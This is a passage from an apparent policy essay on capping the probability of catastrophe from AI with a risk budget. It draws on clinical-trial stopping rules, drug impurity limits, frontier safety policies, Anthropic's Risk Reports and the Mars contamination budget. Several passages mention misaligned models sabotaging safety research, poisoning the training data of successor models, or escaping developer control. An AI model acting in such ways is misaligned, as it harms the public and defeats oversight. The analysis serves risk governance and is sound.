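Both methods require the committee to fix the number of looks and their spacing in advance. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that requirement with what they called a spending function. Let t be the share of the planned data that has come in, and let α(t) be the part of the 5% that the committee may have used by then. The function rises from α(0) = 0 to α(1) = 0.05. At look number k, the committee sets its threshold so that, for a drug with no effect,

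P(the result first crosses a threshold at look k) = α(tₖ) − α(tₖ₋₁)

A result can cross for the first time only once, so these probabilities add up exactly, without the overcounting of the union bound. One function that closely follows Pocock's thresholds is

α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

and one that behaves like O'Brien and Fleming's is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This second formula gives the chance that a random walk, with no tendency to rise or fall, has reached a height of 1.96 by time t.

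| Share of data | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Spent so far, Pocock type | Spent so far, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 5% | 5% |

A committee that uses the O'Brien–Fleming function and skips the look at 40% loses nothing, because the whole 1.1% is available at 60%. It can also add a look, but not because the results have started to seem promising. The timing of the look would then depend partly on luck, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

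These percentages don't measure harm to patients. Suppose that 3,000 people join a trial and half of them are assigned to receive the drug. When a fifth of the data is in, a committee on the O'Brien–Fleming schedule has used only 0.001 percentage points of its 5% error budget, but 300 of the 1,500 have already taken the drug, and any injuries it causes quickly have already happened to them. Citing O'Brien–Fleming as a precedent for back-loading a catastrophe budget therefore requires a separate argument that later exposure is safer.

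The thresholds are also wrong for stopping a trial because of danger. A committee that waited for one-in-200,000 evidence of injury would leave patients at risk for months. The European stopping rules for healthy volunteers require only one serious reaction that the drug may have caused. It makes sense to require much stronger evidence for accepting good news about a drug than for acting on bad news, because a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken approval.

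### Impurities and short exposures

Manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in medicines, and some of these can damage DNA and cause cancer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, covers these impurities in a guideline known as M7. The current version, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), sets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms (µg) a day for a lifetime, which corresponds to a theoretical cancer risk of one in 100,000.

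Like the linear model for radiation, the guideline assumes that risk rises in proportion to total dose. A company can calculate a specific limit for a chemical that researchers have tested on animals. Ethylene oxide gives tumours to half of all rats at a daily dose of 21.3 milligrams (mg) per kilogram. Dividing that dose by 50,000 reduces the risk from one in two to one in 100,000, which gives a limit of about 21 µg a day for a person who weighs 50 kg. ICH calls the risk figures highly hypothetical and expects the true risk to be much lower.

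At 1.5 µg a day for 70 years, a person takes in 38.3 mg. The guideline allows more per day for shorter treatments, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA issues guidance on DNA-mutating pharma impurities* (2015) lists the same four limits in the American version. But short treatments are still allowed much less than 38.3 mg in total, even when each daily limit is multiplied by the longest treatment it covers. If only total dose mattered, a patient could receive the full 38.3 mg over any period, however short.

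| Length of treatment | Daily limit | Largest total | Share of lifetime allowance | Theoretical cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 120 µg | 3.6 mg | 9% | 0.9 in a million |
| Up to 12 months | 20 µg | 7.3 mg | 19% | 1.9 in a million |
| Up to 10 years | 10 µg | 36.5 mg | 95% | 9.5 in a million |
| Lifetime (70 years) | 1.5 µg | 38.3 mg | 100% | 10 in a million |

The difference is greatest for a single dose, where the guideline permits 0.12 mg, about 1/320 of the lifetime total. ICH describes the gap as a safety factor that grows as treatment gets shorter. It also calls for a lower risk in early trials, one in a million instead of one in 100,000, because nobody has yet shown that the drug has any benefit. Six months at 20 µg a day comes to about 3.7 mg, which stays within that stricter risk level.

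Because the daily limit falls in steps as treatment gets longer, a longer treatment is sometimes allowed less impurity in total. A two-month treatment may deliver 1.2 mg, a third of the total allowed for one month. Eleven years at 1.5 µg a day adds up to 6 mg, while ten years at 10 µg a day adds up to 36.5 mg. A patient who stays for 15 years on a drug approved for ten exceeds the lifetime total by about 40%, which ICH considers negligible. For drugs taken at intervals, the guideline counts doses instead of calendar time, so a weekly injection for two years counts as 104 days, and each injection may contain 20 µg.

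A drug's category can also change. The 2023 version moved HIV drugs from the ten-year group to the lifetime group because of advances in treatment. This lowered their limit from 10 µg a day to 1.5 µg. A drug for severe Alzheimer's disease may have a limit of 10 µg a day even if some patients take it for longer than ten years, because their life expectancy is short.

M7 limits the risk from each impurity much more strictly than the total risk to each patient. A medicine with two impurities may contain 1.5 µg of each in a daily dose. With three or more, the lifetime limit on their sum is generally 5 µg a day, for a theoretical risk of about 3.3 in 100,000. A patient who takes several medicines can receive that much from each. Under the guideline, a manufacturer below the limit has no need to go lower, the opposite of the ALARA principle in radiation protection. M7's rule is easier to defend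 for a theoretical cancer risk of one in 100,000, when more than one person in three gets cancer anyway, than for a 1% chance of catastrophe.

### What carries over to staged AI releases

AI developers who release a model to a small group first are using the logic of phase 1 trials. The benefit for a catastrophe risk budget depends on whether a flaw can show up in a small release without causing a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe after a full release. If a limited release can't cause the catastrophe, and reveals four out of five such flaws through lesser incidents, the risk falls to 0.2%. If the limited release is just as likely to cause the catastrophe as the full one, the risk stays at 1%, just as Smith's chance of at least one injury stayed the same.

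In the TGN1412 trial, the number of volunteers limited how many people could be harmed, because the antibody could not spread to anyone else. (Some medicines can spread, and the developers of a cancer treatment made from a live herpesvirus had to check whether patients passed it on to people at home.) The number of users does not limit the harm from an AI model in this way. A single user who gets help with a biological weapon, or a single copy that escapes its developer's control, could harm people who have never used the model. A developer therefore gains more safety by limiting what the model can do at first, much as a drug trial raises the dose slowly, than by limiting only the number of users. It could, for instance, withhold the model's most dangerous abilities or its access to outside systems.

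The waiting time between stages should likewise depend on how the harm would develop. An hour of use might be enough to show that a model crashes the systems it runs on, but it would reveal nothing about a plot that takes a user six months. Withdrawing the model in month three might not prevent the harm, as with fialuridine.

Consent rules from drug trials are hard to apply to catastrophic risks. The Royal Statistical Society wants trial volunteers to know everything about the design except who receives the placebo, to see numerical estimates of the risk, and to have insurance. A developer could offer all of this to early users, but the billions of people outside the trial need it most, and an insurer could not pay them after the worst disasters.

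A global catastrophe has no control group, because everyone lives in the same world as the model. This matters less for sudden disasters than for gradual ones. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men given the drug reacted and neither of the two on placebo did. A standard statistical test gives a 3.6% probability that chance alone would produce this pattern. Everyone was far more certain than that that the drug was responsible, because healthy men on placebo almost never suffer organ failure within a day. Similarly, a sudden catastrophe clearly linked to a model would need no control group, but a slow rise in cyberattacks would, because attacks might have increased without the model. A developer could then learn more by giving some customers access later than others and comparing them.

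A clean record can contribute little evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a regulator would need about 6,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to demonstrate a risk below 0.05% per release, or about 3,000 years without one to demonstrate a risk below 2.75 in a million per day. A billion safe conversations with one model don't make up for this lack of evidence, because they all share whatever flaw the model has. The regulator will have to rely mainly on lesser incidents, tests and knowledge of how the model works.

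Error spending applies to those tests more directly than to the releases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, a safety test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once released. The release then uses 0.05 percentage points of the risk budget. Now suppose the developer may make up to five independent attempts, with only superficial changes after each failure. A dangerous model then passes 23% of the time, and the release uses 0.23 percentage points. A regulator could prevent this by capping the total chance of a false pass at 5%, with 1% for each of the five attempts. A developer who has repaired the model could ask for a new allowance, but would have to show that the danger has changed and not just the test score.

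The impurity limits suggest a way to decide how much of the risk budget a trial period may use. ICH allows a tenth of its usual risk while a drug's benefit is unproven, and never lets a short treatment use the whole lifetime allowance. A regulator who would accept a 0.05% risk for a useful model could allow 0.005% for its pilot release, and grant the rest only after the pilot had shown some benefit. The pilot's share would count towards the 0.05%. Otherwise each new pilot would bring its own allowance, as each new medicine does under M7, and the total risk would have no limit.

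## How AI developers' safety policies limit risk today

AI developers already hold back some training runs and releases on safety grounds, but they mostly base these decisions on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They publish their rules in frontier safety policies, which twelve companies had by 2025.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A typical policy starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or the tests can't rule it out, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going ahead. For example, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched each level of capability with a set of protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it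 could not provide those protections before a model reached the next level.

Such a rule can delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A threshold is easier to apply than a risk budget, because testers can check whether a model completes a dangerous task but can't directly observe its probability of causing a catastrophe. But a threshold doesn't limit the total risk from all models. Suppose a policy's safeguards cut the risk from each dangerous model from 1% to 0.05%. Twenty such models can add up to 1%, and the policy gives the developer no reason to refuse the twenty-first. Models just below the threshold need no extra safeguards, and 100 of them at 0.01% each could also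 add up to 1%.

The threshold also doesn't determine how strong the safeguards must be. If an unprotected model carries a 1% risk and the developer will accept 0.05%, the safeguards have to remove 95% of the risk. Safeguards that remove 90% would leave twice the acceptable amount. A developer that hasn't decided how much risk to accept can't tell whether either level is enough.

### Anthropic's current policy

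The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. For each, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make once a model crosses it.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
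| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same for well-funded groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to about five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Neither users, thieves, company insiders nor the AI itself will be likely to cause catastrophic harm |

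The last column contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of them but does not promise to follow them unilaterally, because it thinks if a careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

The threshold for automated research is the most exact. It is a doubling of the pace of progress, which means making two years' normal progress in one. If models' effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. This threshold measures the speed of progress, so someone drawing up a risk budget would still have to estimate how likely that speed is to lead to catastrophe.

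Anthropic's policy sets no ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. Its test is whether people become "significantly more likely" to cause harm. Two assessors could agree that a model raises the annual chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.13% but disagree about whether that increase is significant. The policy also defines catastrophic risk loosely, as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so it is unclear whether an attack that killed 100,000 people would count. The policy has no budget period either. Anthropic has to report on its risks every three to six months, but it doesn't have to add one report's risks to the next.

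An earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), came closer to a cap. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It gave no figure for an acceptable level, and it could always change the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the February 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic had expressly kept the option of dropping key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

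Under the current version of its safety policy, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. A cap is meant to restrain this kind of case-by-case weighing. The company promises that if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise applies only while it keeps the lead.

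In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He rightly argues that the danger depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for the risk from AI. A risk budget allows for this by limiting the risk that remains after the developer has made those choices, so a developer that chooses well uses less of the budget. Radiation limits work the same way for nuclear power plants, whose operators largely control how much radiation their workers receive.

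### What the other policies leave out

The 2025 versions of the other leading policies are also based on model capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The test in Meta's Frontier AI Framework is whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. None of the three gives a maximum probability of catastrophe, a period to which it would apply, or a running total of risk.

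xAI's policy of August 2025 did include a number. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in tests. This limits how often the safeguards fail, but the risk also depends on how many people ask such questions and what they can do with the answers. If 1,000 would-be attackers each ask once, a model at the limit answers about 50 of them. One who can keep trying will probably get an answer sooner or later.

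Developers revise their safety policies often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so anyone relying on a policy should check the latest version.

The most detailed comparison is by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

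All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. A developer that doesn't do this still sets a tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders have trouble examining that choice. A stated tolerance also makes it easier to notice if the developer later relaxes its standard.

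Campos, Murray and Papadatos helped write both the comparison and the framework that supplied its criteria, so a low score partly means that a company doesn't follow SaferAI's approach. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Neither limitation weakens the finding about risk tolerance much, since a budget needs a written limit. The comparison predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which doesn't give a figure either.

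European rules are more demanding. The EU's AI Act puts obligations on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer must decide in advance what would make each risk acceptable, usually by defining measurable tiers of capability. It must also allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges each risk and the model's overall risk acceptable.

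Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm under the Code, but they may express these estimates in words. Each developer proposes its own tiers and applies them to one model at a time. Two companies can therefore follow the Code while accepting very different risks, and neither has to add up the risk from successive models.

California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be easier to show that a developer had broken a promise to keep its total risk below 1% than a promise to keep it "acceptable", so the law gives companies some reason to avoid numerical limits.

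### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, come closest to a risk account. Anthropic (2026) introduced them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Each covers every model the company has released and still offers on a chosen date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already assessed. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards for each type of danger, then give an overall assessment.

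The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and describes the situation as of 15 July. Its misalignment analysis focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but Axios reports that the company used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A risk budget that covered only released models would have excluded Model 2.

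The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out how Anthropic analyses this danger. The company defines the risk as the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned behaviour by the covered models. It then separates three sources:

- misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of eight described routes, such as a model that corrupts safety research or poisons the training data of later models
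- misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm in some other way
- misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately creates.

Anthropic rates the last two as low. To analyse the eight routes in more detail, it divides misalignment into three kinds and rates how likely each is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm | Harm left after safeguards |
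|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with likelihood) | Low |

This method suits a risk budget because Anthropic assesses the models together, so it can count a shared flaw once, instead of once for each model. Anthropic also counts harm from internal use, which a rule about releases would leave out.

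The measure itself is less suitable for a budget because, like Banerjee and Raju's, it combines the size of a disaster with its probability, and a budget needs the probability on its own. The definition also does not specify a unit of harm, such as deaths, or a time period.

Each report also covers only a single date. If a developer releases a model in March and withdraws it in June, a July report does not have to assess it, even though the model exposed people to risk for three months. A budget needs a record of that past risk as well as an estimate of the risk that current models may still pose.

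### Why "low" cannot be added up

Anthropic's risk ratings have changed little in wording, even when the company believed that the risk had risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models deployed by the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It later rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

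The August report raised the rating for misalignment risk to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The models may therefore have been riskier all along than Anthropic had thought, rather than becoming more dangerous since February. In that case, a risk budget would also need a correction for the earlier months.

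No one can tell from these words how much of a budget the models use. Suppose "very low" means a probability of catastrophe between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "low" means between 0.1% and 1%. The change in August could then be a rise from 0.09% to 0.11%, which hardly matters, or a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1%. Under a 1% ceiling, a "low" risk might use anywhere from a tenth of the budget to all of it.

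Adding the ratings makes the problem worse. Three dangers each rated "low" could total anything from 0.3% to 3%. A total of 0.3% might still count as "low", but 3% would be three times the ceiling.

Anthropic's verbal ratings are also hard to multiply into an overall probability. It rates known misalignment as high in likelihood, low in harm and low in what the safeguards would miss. Suppose the harm rating stands for the chance that misalignment would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, "high" means 50% to 100% and "low" means 1% to 10%. The product then lies between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The ratings identify which parts of the argument Anthropic finds reassuring, but they are too imprecise to establish how reassuring the whole argument should be.

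A one-word error in a risk rating is also easy to miss. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 has two versions, and their passages on this risk differ only in the rating. In one, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains that risk is low", and in the other, it writes "very low". The second version probably corrects a slip, since the rating before August was "very low". A reader could not have told from the rest of the passage which rating was right.

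Outside review helps improve the argument but doesn't give a regulator a figure to enter in the budget. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support the claim. This does not by itself imply that the risk is higher.

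In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in models' capabilities. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low". A risk budget could reflect the lower confidence by counting a higher risk estimate against the limit, but a one-word rating may not change.

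Verbal ratings have a reasonable defence, because nobody can calculate the probability that a model will sabotage safety research, and a figure such as 0.37% would look far more certain than it is. But a developer that believes the risk is between 0.01% and 0.5% can publish that range, and a cautious regulator can then add up the upper ends of such ranges.

A developer that prefers words to numbers could define the words as ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. Anthropic's scale would have to be much finer at the low end, since a 10% risk is ten times a 1% ceiling.

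Publishing numbers would also give developers a stronger reason to underestimate risk, as Koessler and colleagues warned about risk limits in general. Developers also have a reason to underestimate risk when they describe it in words, and outsiders are then less likely to detect it. A developer and METR might both call a risk "low" without knowing that the developer would put it at 0.01% and METR at 0.5%, a 50-fold difference that published numbers would reveal.

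### What Anthropic decided in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three limits that apply whether or not a new model crosses a threshold. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones.

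News reports did not always distinguish the pause in pretraining from the pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six-week delay as a delay to the model itself. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a paragraph from Amodei's essay about pretraining, which moved from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, report the pause in releases separately. A risk budget has to treat the two pauses separately because training a model and releasing it carry different risks.

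The delay to pretraining limits how long a model is in service, but by itself it saves very little of a ten-year risk budget. In the earlier example, a model adds 0.02% risk at launch and 0.015% in each year of service. If the model would otherwise stay in use until the end of the period, starting six weeks later reduces the total by about 0.0017 percentage points. The launch risk stays the same unless the developer makes the model safer in the meantime. If six weeks of extra work cut the launch risk by a quarter, that would save 0.005 points, about three times as much as the delay.

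The benefit therefore depends on what Anthropic does with the time. It plans to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is "not satisfied" with progress by January. This makes the length of the delay depend on risk, but he hasn't said what level of risk would satisfy him.

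Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research during the delay will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay is less significant given how much faster Anthropic's progress has recently become. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of a year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

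While the pause in general release lasts, the public can't use the new models, so they add no launch risk and no daily risk from public use to the budget. This should greatly reduce the danger that a customer uses a new model to help make a weapon. Models already on the market remain in use, and thieves could still steal the new models' weights.

Keeping a model off the market may reduce misalignment risk much less. In the August report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from outside use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the misalignment that it knows about or expects only in certain situations. If nine-tenths of a model's misalignment risk comes from internal use, withholding it from release removes only the remaining tenth. Staff might also use an unreleased model more, because they wouldn't have to share computers with customers.

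The 14-day wait briefly limits one kind of internal exposure and lets Anthropic study a new model before the model helps build its successor. Lotz reports that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a legal speed limit. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

How much Anthropic reduces risk by waiting before it uses a new model in research depends on how quickly testers find flaws. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, and Anthropic would fix any flaw it found before using the model in research.

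| Length of wait | Chance of an undiscovered flaw, if testers have a 1% chance of finding it each day | The same, if they have a 10% chance each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 14 days | 0.87% | 0.23% |
| 60 days | 0.55% | 0.002% |
| 90 days | 0.40% | Under 0.0001% |

A two-week wait achieves most of the possible risk reduction if testers find flaws quickly, but if they find them slowly, 40% of the original risk remains even after 90 days. A regulator could instead set an acceptable chance of an undiscovered flaw and let the wait last as long as needed to reach it. Reaching 0.1% would take the fast testers 22 days and the slow ones about 230.

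A wait also reduces the number of models a developer can build one after another. If each new model takes 90 days and depends on the last, a developer can build about 40 in ten years. Adding a 14-day wait to each cuts this to about 35, and a 90-day wait cuts it to about 20. The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers can keep using older models during the wait. If each model carried the same risk, building 20 instead of 40 would halve the upper limit on the total risk. But a developer might make each model a larger advance, which could raise the risk per model.

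Anthropic may say more about this soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a company roadmap from October treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards for each model.

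## Dividing the budget among developers and model releases

In the 1960s, scientists set a ceiling on the chance that spacecraft would contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth, then divided it among countries and missions. This is the closest precedent for dividing an AI risk budget among developers and releases, because the harm would have been irreversible, rival programmes could each have caused it, and there were no past cases from which to estimate its probability.

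### The Mars contamination budget

Microbes from a single spacecraft might have ruined biologists' search for native life on Mars. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) calculated in *Contamination of Mars* that one microbe reproducing only once a month could, with no other limits on its growth, populate Martian soil as densely as Earth's in under ten years.

NASA's first rule, from 1959, required any payload that might hit another world to be sterile. According to Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975), engineers could not guarantee this for large, complex equipment, so NASA came to accept a small probability of contamination.

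The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance of completing a long series of biological experiments on Mars before anyone contaminated the planet. That left a one-in-1,000 chance of failure for the whole programme, which they assumed would include 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. They used the number of missions and the chance that a microbe would escape and multiply to calculate how clean each spacecraft had to be.

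The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, used their method in 1964 with its own numbers. Each member present at a study group in Florence gave a best estimate for every input. COSPAR then recommended at most a one-in-10,000 chance that a lander carried even one living microbe, and at most a three-in-100,000 chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter accidentally hit the planet. It also adopted the one-in-1,000 ceiling for the whole period of biological exploration. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* dates that ceiling to 1964, while the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* dates it to 1969.

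The United States received 44% of the one-in-1,000 risk budget. NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided this share among missions according to their type and the number of flights he expected. Hall explains that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters, because accurate guidance was often enough to keep them within their shares without the expensive decontamination that landers needed. Each of the two Viking launches, which carried landers, still received one in 10,000, and together they took 45% of the American share.

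To turn a mission's share into a standard of cleanliness, planners used a formula that Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, write as

P(contamination) ≈ m × g

where m is the average number of living microbes that the spacecraft releases and g is the chance that any one of them survives, multiplies and contaminates the planet. (The formula treats the microbes' fates as independent, although they all depend on the same unknown conditions on Mars.) With a share of one in 10,000, the number of microbes allowed depends entirely on g:

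| Estimate | Chance that one microbe multiplies (g) | Microbes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, Mars as a whole | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1978, polar caps | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1978, below the surface elsewhere | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1978, surface elsewhere | Below 1 in 10 billion | Over 1 million |

The ceiling stayed the same, but over eight years the number of microbes a mission could release on most of the Martian surface rose at least a millionfold. New knowledge justified some of this increase. The Viking landers had found no organic compounds, and their results suggested that the soil contained a strong oxidant. But the estimates of g were still largely guesses. According to the National Academies, they varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

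The scientists who supplied the guesses came to object to the practice. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) recounts that an advisory board gave NASA a figure of less than one in 100 trillion for the outer planets only so that the agency could show on paper that it was meeting its limits. A committee of the same board wrote that "the assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate". Barengoltz and colleagues also objected that each mission's share depended on a forecast of how many others would fly, and that new projects kept negotiating special values and asking for waivers.

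In 1984, COSPAR replaced the probability budget with categories based on the destination and the type of mission. By 2006, a Mars lander could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, unless it was looking for life, in which case it had to be sterilised down to 30. Like AI developers' capability thresholds, these limits are much easier to check than a probability. But the National Academies note that a fixed standard of cleanliness still implies some value of g if it is meant to keep the chance of contamination low. The limits also apply to each mission separately, so the permitted total grows with the number of missions.

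An AI risk budget has the same weakness as the Mars budget. If assessors decided that some step towards catastrophe was 1,000 times less likely than they had thought, a 1% ceiling could allow 1,000 times as many releases. Sagan and his co-authors thought that in a genuine dispute, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wanted to relax the standard. An AI regulator could apply this principle by acting on a higher risk estimate at once but accepting a lower one only after independent review.

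### Four ways to share 1%

Suppose five AI developers each plan four releases over ten years, under a 1% ceiling. Equal shares give each developer 0.2%, or 0.05% per release. These shares add up to 1%, and any flaws the models have in common can only lower the true total.

Equal shares are simple, but they reward companies for splitting up. A developer that divided itself into two companies could claim 0.4%. A developer of less capable models would also receive as much as a frontier developer, and might leave most of its share unused while the frontier developer had to cancel useful releases.

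A regulator could instead divide the budget by computing power or by capability. A developer with 40% of the industry's computing power would receive a risk budget of 0.4%, or 0.1% for each of its four releases, while one with 10% and the same number of releases would receive 0.025% per release. This allows for the likelihood that more capable models are harder to make safe. But it also lets a company impose more risk by buying more chips, which is a poor incentive for a budget meant to limit danger.

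Allocating the budget by expected benefit would get the most out of each unit of risk. The regulator would rank the proposed releases by benefit per unit of catastrophe probability and approve them from the top until the budget ran out. Suppose one model would bring $20 billion in benefits at a risk of 0.05%, and another would bring $10 billion at 0.01%. The second brings $10 billion per hundredth of a percentage point and the first only $4 billion, so the regulator should approve the smaller project before the larger one. The ratio for the last release approved is the price of risk. This method depends on estimates of benefit, which developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

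Stanford Research Institute proposed something similar for space missions, because planners could not tell from fixed shares which division would produce the most valuable programme. Planners would set a penalty for contamination, multiply it by each plan's probability of causing it, and subtract the result from the plan's scientific value. They would then choose the plan with the highest remaining value. If that plan exceeded the permitted probability of contamination, they would raise the penalty and try again. In a worked example for a mission to Jupiter, the institute tried penalties of 100,000, 50,000 and 75,000 units of value.

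An auction would let developers set the price of risk. The regulator could sell 100 permits, each for a risk of 0.01%, and allow developers to resell them. Suppose developer A can cut a model's risk by 0.03 percentage points for $30 million, while the same cut would cost developer B $300 million. If B buys three permits from A for $50 million each, B saves $150 million and A makes $120 million after paying for its extra safety work. The total risk stays the same. A global catastrophe threatens the same people whichever developer causes it, so trading does not concentrate the harm on anyone, as it could if nuclear sites traded permits for radiation.

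But bids reflect what a release is worth to the company, which may differ greatly from its value to everyone else. A rich developer could also buy permits just to keep rivals out. The most serious problem is measuring the risk. At $50 million a permit, a developer that persuades the regulator that a release carries a risk of 0.02% instead of 0.05% saves $150 million without making anything safer. Trading therefore makes sense only if someone other than the developer estimates the risk. Until those estimates are reliable, equal shares with a limit on related companies are probably safer, even though they waste some of the budget.

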